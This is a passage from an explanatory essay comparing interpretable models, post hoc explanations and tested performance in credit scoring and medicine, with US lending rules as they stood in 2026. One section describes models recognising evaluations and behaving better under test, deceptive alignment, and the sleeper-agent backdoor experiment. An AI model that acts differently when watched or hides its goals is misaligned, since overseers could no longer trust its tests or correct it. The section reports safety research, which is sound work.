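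Explanations of average behaviour make poor audits because they pick out the inputs that account for most of the variation in scores, and the lender and regulator may already agree about those. Blattner and colleagues prove that the best audit uses the inputs that best predict their disagreement. If the regulator is worried about a gap between racial groups, it should look at the inputs that best predict an applicant's race, even if they are poor predictors of default.

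An unrestricted model can avoid some conflicts between vendor and buyer without an audit. For example, a hospital may buy a model from a vendor whose patients were, on average, younger than its own. If both want the most accurate prediction for each patient, an unrestricted model can satisfy both, given enough data. A simple model has to be less accurate for some patients to be more accurate for others, and the vendor and the hospital would choose differently which patients to favor.

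To test the theory, Blattner and colleagues used about 300,000 credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012, with 518 inputs per person. They simulated a lender that used boosted trees and a regulator that wanted smaller gaps between minority and other borrowers. They inferred minority status from names and addresses. The simple models and the audits each used five inputs. The results below come from borrowers outside the training data and assume that the lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 85%. The approval gap is the difference in approval rates between majority and minority borrowers.

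| Policy | Approval gap (percentage points) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex model, no rule | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Simple model, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Simple model, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 0.1142 |
| Complex model, audit of average behaviour | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex model, audit aimed at the gap | 0.0 | 0.1031 |

Both audits left the lender with better predictions than either simple model, and the targeted audit closed the approval gap. The audit of average behaviour relied mostly on past delinquency, while the targeted audit included inputs such as the borrower's average card limit. But after the targeted audit, average predicted repayment still differed by 4.0 percentage points between the groups, slightly more than the 3.5 points under the regulator's simple model. In a second test, where the regulator cared about losses in a recession, the choice of audit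 made little difference because similar inputs predicted ordinary and recession defaults.

However, a linear model with five inputs is a weak baseline. On the same data, a linear model with all 518 inputs had a squared error of 0.0959, which closes about 85% of the gap between the lender's simple model and its boosted trees. A logistic regression on all the inputs had an AUC of 0.863, against 0.867 for the trees. Most of the simple model's apparent loss of accuracy therefore comes from using only five inputs. Nobody could follow a model with 518 inputs, but a model could have many more than five and still have far fewer than 518. Blattner and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten and twenty inputs and reached the same conclusion, but they didn't try an additive model with curves, which is what Rudin would probably propose.

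A targeted audit also finds only the harm it targets, whereas someone reading a scorecard may notice a problem that nobody was looking for. The regulator can run several audits, but it has to think of each harm first.

In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) defend inspecting models after they are trained but before they are used. A rule that limits lenders to interpretable models is rigid because it applies before anyone has trained a model on the data. Penalties for bad results come later, and may punish a lender for a recession it didn't cause. Inspection avoids both problems. Regulators can rarely inspect human decision-making in advance, since a loan officer's policy isn't written down, but an algorithm is complete before it is applied to its first case. Gillis and colleagues concede that such inspections can cost more, because the regulator may need the training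 data and the skill to evaluate a complicated process.

### Using a complex model to build an interpretable one

A lender can also use a complex model to find the useful inputs and then build an interpretable model from them. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, tried this on loans from the peer-to-peer platform Lending Club. They trained XGBoost on 87 inputs, ranked the inputs with SHAP and fitted an Explainable Boosting Machine, the additive model described earlier, to the highest-ranked ones. Using more than ten inputs brought no substantial improvement.

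The researchers then looked for terms that made no financial sense. When they gave the additive model every input, it learned a pairwise term that implied more risk for people with high incomes and small loans than for people with low incomes and large loans. Pairwise terms improved the F1 score by at most 0.4%, so a lender could leave them all out.

SHAP's mistakes do less harm when lenders use it to choose inputs for an interpretable model than when they use it to write refusal letters. If SHAP ranks a useless input too high, the final model may get slightly worse, and lenders can detect this by testing the model on later loans. The reasons given to applicants still come from the interpretable model.

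On these data, though, the complex model seems to have been unnecessary. With all the inputs, the additive model had a higher AUC than XGBoost (0.674 against 0.669), and logistic regression was close behind at 0.665. The additive model's ranking had the same top ten inputs as SHAP's, and logistic regression's had nine of them. Schwartz and colleagues did not tune XGBoost extensively, and they recommend it for this step mainly because it ranked the inputs fastest.

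The mixed approach is more useful when the complex model clearly outperforms the interpretable one, because the gap is a sign that the interpretable model has missed a pattern. A complex model can also speed up the search for an interpretable one, as boosted trees do for the tree-search algorithm GOSDT.

### Taking the model itself apart

Choosing inputs this way requires a list of named inputs, which a language model doesn't have. For language models, the case for explaining afterwards rests on post hoc decomposition, which breaks the trained model into parts. Rudin's objection to programs that only imitate a model's outputs doesn't apply to this method, because researchers can test a claim about a part of the model by changing that part.

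Sharkey and colleagues describe three steps for explaining a trained network: split it into parts, propose what each part does, and check whether the proposal predicts the network's behaviour. To find where a language model stores information about capitals, for example, a researcher can run it on "the capital of France is", replace one internal activation with its value from the same sentence about Italy, and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. This locates the parts that make the two answers differ, but it misses parts that contribute the same information to both, such as that the answer is a city. A more demanding test is to replace parts of the network with simple handmade ones, as Cammarata and co-workers did in 2020 to check their account of how an image network detects curves.

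Academic researchers now present this as a practical method. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, describes how to find the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour and adjust them to change the output. The best-known advocate at the AI companies is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells complex models and so has a commercial interest in this approach. In *The urgency of interpretability* (2025), he compares the goal to an MRI scan for AI and thinks it may be achievable, but warns that AI capabilities are advancing faster than interpretability research.

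The parts that researchers can name don't yet account for everything a model does. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers inserted a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4, so that the model had to work from the autoencoder's reconstruction of its activations. The quality of its predictions fell to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. They also say that researchers have often treated hypotheses as conclusions, and that some convincing interpretations later turned out to be false. If editing a part changes the output as expected, that is good evidence that the part matters, but weaker evidence that researchers have labelled it correctly.

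Defenders can reply that a finished model's weights stay fixed, so researchers can return to it with better tools. For example, autoencoders trained on general text usually lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, but those trained on chats had one. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap's new look at Llama's neurons made them seem far less mixed. A hospital that kept a copy of its model and a patient's data could investigate the patient's death years later with methods that don't exist today. But better methods might also overturn the analysis that persuaded the hospital to use the model.

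Sharkey and colleagues are open to training models to be interpretable, as well as explaining them afterwards. They suggest that training purely for performance may not be the best way to get a model that is both capable and understandable, and that developers could fine-tune an existing model to make it easier to take apart, without training a new one from scratch.

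## The case for relying on tested performance instead of explanations

People who want interpretable models and people who accept explanations after training both think someone should understand a model before others depend on it. A third group, most of whom write about medicine, would let a hospital use a model that nobody understands if careful tests show that patients do better with it. They point out that doctors already judge drugs this way.

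### The comparison with drugs

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London compared medicine with engineering. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it helps. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the relevant causes. London thinks medical knowledge has too many gaps for it to make sense to demand similar explanations from doctors.

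Plausible medical explanations have also led to harmful treatments. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials proved them wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than those who didn't. Since a plausible theory can be this wrong about a treatment, a plausible explanation for a model's output is weak evidence that the output is right.

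London therefore wants a central test to be how accurate a model is compared with the available alternatives, and calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". Regulators would approve a model for a named task, as they approve a drug for named conditions. Developers would test it on data from varied settings and then in trials comparing it with usual care, and hospitals would keep checking it after adoption.

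One of London's examples is a neural network that ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Hospitals had been sending asthma patients straight to intensive care, where fewer of them died. London argues that the network was right about who would die under usual care, but that using it to decide who needs care would be a mistake. The remedy is to test a model on the exact decision it will inform. That works if the testers realise that predicting who will die under usual care is different from deciding who needs care, which may be hard to see without looking at what the model has learned.

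### Doubts about explanations themselves

London's argument leaves open whether explanations might still be a useful extra. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (*Science*, 2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue that requiring post hoc explanations would do more harm than good. They say such explanations produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. Changing a few pixels in a scan can produce a very different explanation, and even experts can't say why. After an accident, an investigator may have to piece together partial explanations of several models inside one device. A legal requirement could also push developers towards models that are easy to approximate but less accurate on scans and genetic data.

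In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, also from 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam came to a similar view about decisions on individual patients. They accept that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour. But a doctor looking at one scan has only intuition to judge whether an explanation makes sense. If a heat map highlights a kidney, the doctor can't tell whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommend thorough validation across diverse populations as a more direct way to protect patients.

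This is an argument for more testing than regulators usually require. Babic and colleagues pointed out that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared most AI devices through a route that requires only substantial equivalence to a device already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. They want trials for at least some higher-risk devices. A hospital that gives up explanations without getting trials in return has one less safeguard.

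### What people do with explanations

Whether explanations protect anyone depends partly on their readers, and researchers have tested this. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices on Manhattan's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. The first experiment split 1,250 online workers into five groups. Two groups saw the model's formula, which used either two or eight facts about an apartment. Two others saw the same predictions without the formula, and the fifth had no model.

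People who saw the two-fact formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the outputs of the eight-fact model, even though everyone would have done better, on average, by accepting the model's prices for ordinary apartments than by adjusting them. The researchers then tested who would notice a mistake by inventing an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see that figure in the formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

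The other two experiments suggest that the formula distracted people. When participants made their own estimate before seeing the model, those shown the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. The participants were laypeople paid a few dollars for a short task, whereas a bank's validator may study a scorecard for weeks. The results are therefore evidence against showing busy users a model's workings as a safeguard, but much weaker evidence against Rudin's claim that developers find errors by reading their models.

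Doctors have more expertise and more reason to be careful. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians in 13 American states written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with a systematically biased model's predictions. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

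The biased model cut the clinicians' accuracy from 73.0% to about 62%. Explanations recovered 2.3 percentage points of that, which could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so explanations may be a partial remedy. But even a recovery of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about 4 points less accurate than with no AI.

Two studies of other image explanations also found little benefit. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) found that AI advice improved diagnosis among 109 clinicians. Adding explanations increased trust but did not significantly improve accuracy further. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then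 with AI predictions, then with heat maps as well. The heat maps made no significant difference. The reviewers judged only eight of the 51 studies they covered to be at low risk of bias.

The best result for explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, with or without advice from OpenAI's GPT-4. Some saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation, some saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and some saw its step-by-step reasoning. The group that saw step-by-step reasoning did best. The table shows how much accuracy changed in each experiment, in percentage points, compared with working without AI.

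| Task and AI advice | AI alone | AI with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Respiratory failure, biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |
| Melanoma | +6.1 | No significant further change |
| Brain scans | +5.2 | +6.0 |
| Radiology cases, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning | +5.0 | +12.2 |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists find and correct its errors, but their figures support this only weakly. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis 30.4% of the time if they saw the reasoning and 30.6% if they saw only the answer. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%), so part of the benefit may have come from better advice. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for this. The benefit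 was no longer significant when the analysis was limited to cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, though this excluded many of the cases in which its advice mattered most.

The ranked list prevented fewer mistakes than the bare answer. Radiologists who saw it accepted a wrong first diagnosis between 63% and 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was correct. Doctors are used to such lists, and this familiarity may make the advice look more careful than it is. A regulator that requires "an explanation" without testing the format could therefore make decisions worse.

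### What a trial can miss

None of these experiments shows that testing is enough, because a trial measures an average effect among its participants. Suppose a model raises diagnostic accuracy by 4 percentage points for one group of patients and lowers it by 6 for another. If the second group makes up a tenth of the patients in a trial, the trial will find an average gain of 3 points. At a hospital where that group makes up half the patients, the model would lower average accuracy by 1 point. London's repeated checks could reveal this, as outside validation has done for some hospital models, but only if someone compares the right groups.

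The comparison with drugs is weakest here. A pill contains the same chemical in every hospital, and human bodies differ less between hospitals than record-keeping does. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes how researchers examined a model that predicted deaths in intensive care and found that it relied partly on priest visits. Such a model could pass every test at the hospital that supplied its data but fail where priests visit more patients or none.

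Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply to London and to Ghassemi and her co-authors. They call the choice between testing and explanation a false dichotomy, since a hospital can demand both. Trials are slow and expensive, often enrol unrepresentative patients and can soon be out of date. London mentions that about nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved. Cinà and colleagues see such failure rates as a reason for developers to inspect models and discard implausible ones before patients take part in a trial.

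Cinà and colleagues also think the objection about heat maps applies mainly to images. A pixel has no meaning by itself, but a doctor knows what a glucose level is and can ask whether it should matter for this patient. They reply to the argument about drugs by saying that medicine doesn't treat all its tools alike. Only trained specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because someone has to recognise when it is going wrong. They accept that explanations can be wrong and that users misread them, and recommend better methods and training for users. So far, the experiments on image explanations give little reason to expect training alone to be enough.

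A model's accuracy also doesn't show a person why a decision went against her. Knowing that a lender's model is right about 95% of applicants doesn't help someone in the other 5% find the mistake in her file. Babic and colleagues make an exception for decisions of this kind. When a hospital has too few dialysis machines and a model helps decide who gets one, they would require an interpretable model even if it is less accurate, because patients are entitled to a fair procedure with reasons fixed in advance.

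That exception covers much of lending and criminal justice, where an institution also decides who bears a burden or receives a benefit. The exception doesn't make post hoc explanations adequate, and Ploug and Holm argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (2025) that current concepts of explainability fail to serve patients' interests. A review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. A clinician who takes advice from an unexplained model can still give the patient reasons for the final decision.

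### Models that can recognise a test

Testing depends on the model behaving in the test as it will in use. If a model handles 3,000 randomly chosen cases without failing, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 similar cases. A model that reads chest X-rays cannot distinguish a trial from ordinary use, but a frontier model may detect that a task looks artificial. If it then behaves better than usual, 3,000 successes are weak evidence of what it will do elsewhere.

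*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model acts as its developers want while hiding different goals. It cites a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived safety training, but the researchers had put it there deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often such behaviour arises by itself.

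Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote in May 2025 that models could already tell when someone was evaluating them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he also said that models know, among other things, that someone is probably monitoring their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering.

Many safety researchers have concluded that they need to look inside the model. A deceptive system can produce whatever answers its testers want, but its internal computation should be much harder to fake. Amodei makes a related point about jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Testers can discover a jailbreak only by trying it, whereas someone who could read the model might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

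Nanda (2025), who once shared this view but now rejects it, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that its supporters hold behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. Interpretability methods make errors, and Nanda notes that researchers have no known correct answer to check them against. Proving that something is absent is even harder. Researchers who search a network for deception and find none may have overlooked it, and nobody can say how much of the network they would need to understand to rule that out.

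Nanda doubts that either approach will become highly reliable for systems far more intelligent than people, by which he loosely means a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He is uncertain about this forecast, partly because large numbers of AIs doing research might make breakthroughs that people wouldn't. For earlier systems, he favours combining imperfect methods. Testers could have a second model read the first one's chain of thought, question many copies of a model separately and look for inconsistencies, or tempt a model to misbehave in staged situations.

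Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of deceptive models and an internal method misses 20%. If the failures are independent, the two together miss only 2%. If the internal method misses every model that the tests miss, it adds nothing, and the two together still miss 10%. Nanda argues for keeping interpretability as one of several methods because its errors may differ from those of behavioural tests.

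Intervening on a model's internals can also improve tests of its behaviour. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) draws on Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in its language model Claude Sonnet, where activation steering, which pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction, worked better than more complex methods. If testers can use steering to suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested, its behaviour in the test becomes better evidence of what it would do in use, provided the steering hasn't changed something else that matters.

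## Credit scoring: what interpretable models cost and what lenders must explain

Consumer lending is a good field for measuring what lenders give up by using an interpretable model. Lenders hold tables with meaningful columns, they learn within a few years who defaulted, and American law requires them to give reasons for a refusal. Logistic regression and its close relatives are still the dominant methods for estimating default risk. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Schwartz and colleagues attribute its dominance mainly to its interpretability. But they also cite a November 2024 European Banking Authority report that 54% of European banks were using AI to score applicants or assess their creditworthiness.

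### How large the accuracy gap is

The AUCs below come from three sets of American credit records.

| Records | Inputs | Logistic regression | Additive model | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity credit | 23 | 0.801 | 0.806 | 0.789 |
| Lending Club personal loans | 87 | 0.665 | 0.674 | 0.669 |
| Credit cards opened in 2012 | 518 | 0.863 | Not tested | 0.867 |

The FICO figures come from Rudin and colleagues, the Lending Club figures from Schwartz and colleagues, and the credit card figures from Blattner and colleagues. Compared with logistic regression, boosted trees had an AUC 0.003 higher on the Lending Club personal loans and 0.004 higher on the credit cards, but 0.012 lower on the FICO data. Rudin and colleagues also tested an eight-layer neural network on the FICO data, and its AUC was 0.792. Each model's AUC on the FICO data varied by about 0.02 to 0.03 between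 test samples, so the order of the top few models means little.

We can learn little about interpretability from the credit-card comparison, because the 518-input regression is unreadable too. On the other two datasets, the additive model did at least as well as boosted trees. Schwartz and colleagues still consider it well established that boosted trees outperform logistic regression, and they cite several credit studies that found this. They did not tune their own XGBoost model extensively, so its results may understate how well boosted trees can perform.

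### What the gap means in loans

Turning an AUC into a number of loans takes further assumptions. Suppose 100,000 people apply and 20% of them would default, which is about the rate in the Lending Club data. The lender approves the 80,000 with the lowest predicted risk. Suppose also that the scores of defaulters and repayers follow two bell curves of equal width. The AUC then determines the distance d between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations:

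AUC = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Logistic regression's AUC of 0.665 gives a d of 0.60, and the additive model's 0.674 gives 0.64. The lender's results would be roughly as follows:

| | Logistic regression | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 67,030 | 67,220 |
| Defaulters approved | 12,970 | 12,780 |
| Default rate among approved loans | 16.2% | 16.0% |

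The additive model avoids about 190 defaults and approves 190 more people who repay. If a default costs the lender $5,000 on average, avoiding those defaults saves $950,000, or about $12 per loan. The lender could instead keep the number of defaults at 12,970 and use the additive model to approve about 690 more people who repay. A large bank would probably care about either result. XGBoost's lead over logistic regression is smaller and would mean about 70 fewer defaults.

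Most of the available gain on these loans therefore came from replacing one interpretable model with another. The calculation is only a rough guide, since real scores rarely follow bell curves. Two models can also differ mainly in how they rank very safe applicants, whom the lender would approve anyway.

The same method can estimate how many extra defaults would result from using a model with fewer inputs. Schwartz and colleagues trained their models on loans issued up to July 2015 and tested them on loans from August 2015 to December 2018. They chose inputs for a small additive model from a complex model's ranking, after removing some that largely duplicated higher-ranked ones. The additive model had an AUC of 0.6725 with the remaining 20 inputs, compared with 0.6744 with all 87. Under the assumptions above, dropping 67 inputs would lead to about 40 more defaults per 100,000 applicants,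 but the lender would have far fewer facts to collect, check and explain.

They also tested penalized logistic tree regression, which turns the splits of very small decision trees into yes-or-no inputs for a logistic regression. The regression can then respond to a threshold, such as income below a certain level, or to a combination of two facts. This method predicted less well than both the additive model and XGBoost.

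### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO ran the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge with Google and several universities. Entrants received the home-equity data and had to predict which borrowers would default and explain their predictions. According to Rudin and colleagues, the organisers wanted post hoc explanations of black boxes because they thought no interpretable model would be accurate enough on these data. Rudin led one of the competing teams, so this is a participant's account.

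Her team, from Duke University, submitted an interpretable model instead. It sorts the inputs into groups, such as those about delinquency, gives the applicant a risk score for each group, and combines those scores into a final one. An applicant can see which group counted most against her and look at the facts within it. Sanjeeb Dash, Oktay Günlük and Dennis Wei of IBM Research used short rules made of simple conditions on the inputs. The IBM team won the contest, and FICO gave the Duke team a separate recognition award.

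The additive model in the table's first row has the Duke team's design. It classified 73.8% of borrowers correctly, compared with 72.3% for boosted trees and 72.2% for the neural network. IBM's rules give a yes or no, so AUC is a poor way to compare them with models that rank people. GOSDT's seven-leaf tree is a closer comparison, and it was about as accurate as the complex models. Another additive model used 11 of the 23 inputs, had an AUC of 0.790 and took about three seconds to find.

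Rudin and colleagues argue that if interpretable models do well on this dataset, where the borrowers seem to be unusually risky and hard to tell apart, they should do well on many other high-stakes problems. But when the inputs do little to predict who will default, a complex model has few extra patterns to find, so a simple model can look better than it would on other data.

One of the 23 inputs is an external estimate of the applicant's risk, which condenses much of her credit history into a single number. A readable model that relies on this estimate is only as transparent as the estimate itself. The Duke design hardly uses it, so a lender can avoid the problem by choosing a model like that one.

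### Where complex models may gain more

Economists at the Bank of Spain have reported larger gains. Alonso and Carbo, cited by Schwartz and colleagues, estimated in 2020 and 2021 that machine learning could cut the capital a bank must hold against its loans by 12.4% to 17%. A bank might well accept a less readable model for that saving, but it may not need a complex model to get it, since Schwartz and colleagues' additive model also uses machine learning.

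The gap also depends on the lender's data. In *Corporate default forecasting with machine learning* (2019), Moscatelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy compared machine learning with standard statistical models on loans to Italian firms. Machine learning did substantially better when the models had only financial indicators. Its advantage shrank when they also had good data on how firms had handled their credit, and became negligible when the dataset was small. A lender with good credit data may therefore lose little accuracy by using a simple model, even with a large dataset.

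People with thin credit files (few past loans or cards) are a harder case. Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael (2022), in *Invisible Primes*, compared the decisions of an online lender's model with those a traditional model would have made. The people who gained most from the lender's model had low credit scores and short credit histories but were unlikely to default. But that model used alternative data as well as a more flexible method, so its success doesn't show that the method has to be complex.

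Blattner and Nelson (2021) found in *How Costly Is Noise?* that credit scores predict default less precisely for historically underserved groups, mainly because those groups' credit files contain less information, and much less because of how the scores combine it. A more complex model can't recover facts that nobody recorded. An additive model could use new facts, such as rent payments, and show how much each counted.

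Better default prediction benefits some borrowers more than others. *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), by Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on American mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were disproportionately unlikely to gain from the switch to machine learning. In a simulated credit market, machine learning also widened the differences in interest rates between and within groups.

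A flexible model could cause this change by using other inputs as a proxy for an applicant's race, or by capturing the relationship between permitted inputs and default more closely. Fuster and colleagues attributed the change mainly to the second. A sufficiently flexible additive model could therefore have a similar effect, although its curves would make some of the causes easier to find.

All of these comparisons test models on past loans, and loan records show repayment only for people who received a loan. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a model would perform on applicants whom every lender refused. A new model might make the most difference for those applicants.

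### What lenders must tell people they refuse

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in American lending and requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, or tell them how to get them. Regulation B contains the detailed rules. The same duty applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, brought together the main requirements:

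- The lender must give the principal reasons and can't leave one out.
- It isn't enough to say that the applicant's score was too low or that she didn't meet the lender's internal standards.
- The reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered or scored, even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with credit. The official example is "age of automobile".
- The lender can't just tick the nearest item on a sample form if the real reason was something else.
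- The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act's duty to give reasons for a refusal is much narrower than a duty to explain the model. A lender can comply by naming an applicant's card balances without saying how much lower they would need to be. The law therefore doesn't require an interpretable model, but the lender must know which factors led to each refusal. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires lenders to disclose up to four or five key factors behind a credit score they used, but passing on that list doesn't satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

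For a scorecard, finding the principal reasons takes simple arithmetic. Regulation B's official commentary allows several methods, including comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. The invented 40-year-old had a scorecard total of 15, with 9 points for a past delinquency and 6 for her balances. If people who just passed averaged 4 points for delinquency and 5 for balances, she is 5 points worse on the first and 1 point worse on the second, so her letter should list the past delinquency first. Another acceptable method compares her with all applicants, which could change the order, so a lender using an interpretable model still has some choice about which reasons to give.

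With boosted trees, the lender has to rely on a program such as SHAP to identify the reasons for a refusal. Schwartz and colleagues warn that when two inputs are highly correlated, SHAP may spread the importance across them, or give one a positive value and the other a negative one. Suppose two measures of card debt together account for most of a refusal, but SHAP splits that importance equally between them. Both could rank below a less important factor, and the refusal letter would then give the wrong main reason.

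In its circular, the CFPB concluded that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. A lender couldn't defend itself by saying that it didn't understand its own model. A note to the circular said that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders had to be able to check that the approximation was accurate. The CFPB thought this might not be possible for less interpretable models.

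FinRegLab, an American non-profit, and researchers at Stanford carried out such a check in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022). They tested tools from seven companies, along with open-source methods, on credit models of varying complexity. They looked at whether a tool identified the inputs that drove a prediction, whether different tools agreed and whether a lender could use the results. Some tools reliably identified inputs that mattered to a refusal, even for complex models. No tool was best at every task, and the results depended on how people used the tools.

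That is better evidence for post hoc reasons than a vendor's assurance, but it doesn't necessarily apply to another lender's model. A lender that uses boosted trees has to validate the tool that supplies its reasons as well as the model, while one that uses a scorecard has to validate only the model.

### How the American rules stand in December 2026

The CFPB withdrew the circular effective 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, including a 2023 circular on the sample forms (Federal Register, 2025). It said that it would issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on firms, and that it was cutting its enforcement back to what statutes require. It also called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

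Lenders must still give reasons, because the requirements listed above come from the Act and from Regulation B and its official commentary, not from the circular. The CFPB's explicit statement that complexity is no defence and its warning about post hoc methods no longer apply, but lenders still have to disclose reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Enforcement has weakened more than the rule. In its notice, the CFPB pointed to other federal agencies and the states, which have overlapping regulatory powers, and the Act also lets applicants sue.

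A separate change has removed one reason for lenders to study their models. For decades, Regulation B recognised an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a practice that harmed a protected group without justification, even if the lender hadn't meant to discriminate. In April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule, effective 21 July, that ended this test, narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and changed the terms for special credit programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups. The account of the rule in the Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal news site, mentions no change to the duty to give reasons.

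For example, a lender's model might use inputs that stand in for race, even if no one intended it. Under the old test, the lender had a legal reason to check for this and to look for a fairer model that was equally accurate. Intentional discrimination is still illegal, but a lender that never examines its model is now less likely to face a federal claim over the model's unintended effects.

Two lawsuits could reverse the change. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington in May 2026 but didn't ask the court to block the rule in the meantime. The last brief is due on 12 January 2027, and the Consumer Finance Monitor expects the losing side to appeal. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in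 federal court in Boston on 29 October.

From 1 January 2027, Colorado will also require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). If AI refuses someone a loan or a new account, the bank must show that person all the data it used and offer a way to correct mistakes. This would help an applicant whose file wrongly records a missed payment, but it wouldn't tell her which data mattered, and with a 518-input model the list could be too long for her to check.

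### Guidance for banks on model risk

Bank supervisors are more concerned with losses from bad models than with letters to applicants. From 2011, the main American guidance on model risk was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

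The new guidance gives banks some reason to prefer simple models, because it treats complexity as a source of risk and calls for more rigorous testing of complex and important models. To judge whether a model's design is sound, a bank may examine the theory behind it, but for some models it may be more practical to use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. A bank could therefore use boosted trees and support them with a comparison against a scorecard, which is close to what Rudin's duty to report would require.

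The guidance contains no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it covers ordinary machine-learning models but not generative AI or AI agents. Under the guidance, banks should understand the design and performance of the models they buy, even if vendors withhold the code, data or methods.

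The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, also rescinded a 1997 bulletin on how examiners should review credit-scoring models. The agencies planned to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new term for artificial intelligence, adopted after a recent executive order. The framework covers credit decisions, among other uses, and includes sections on testing, documentation and human control.

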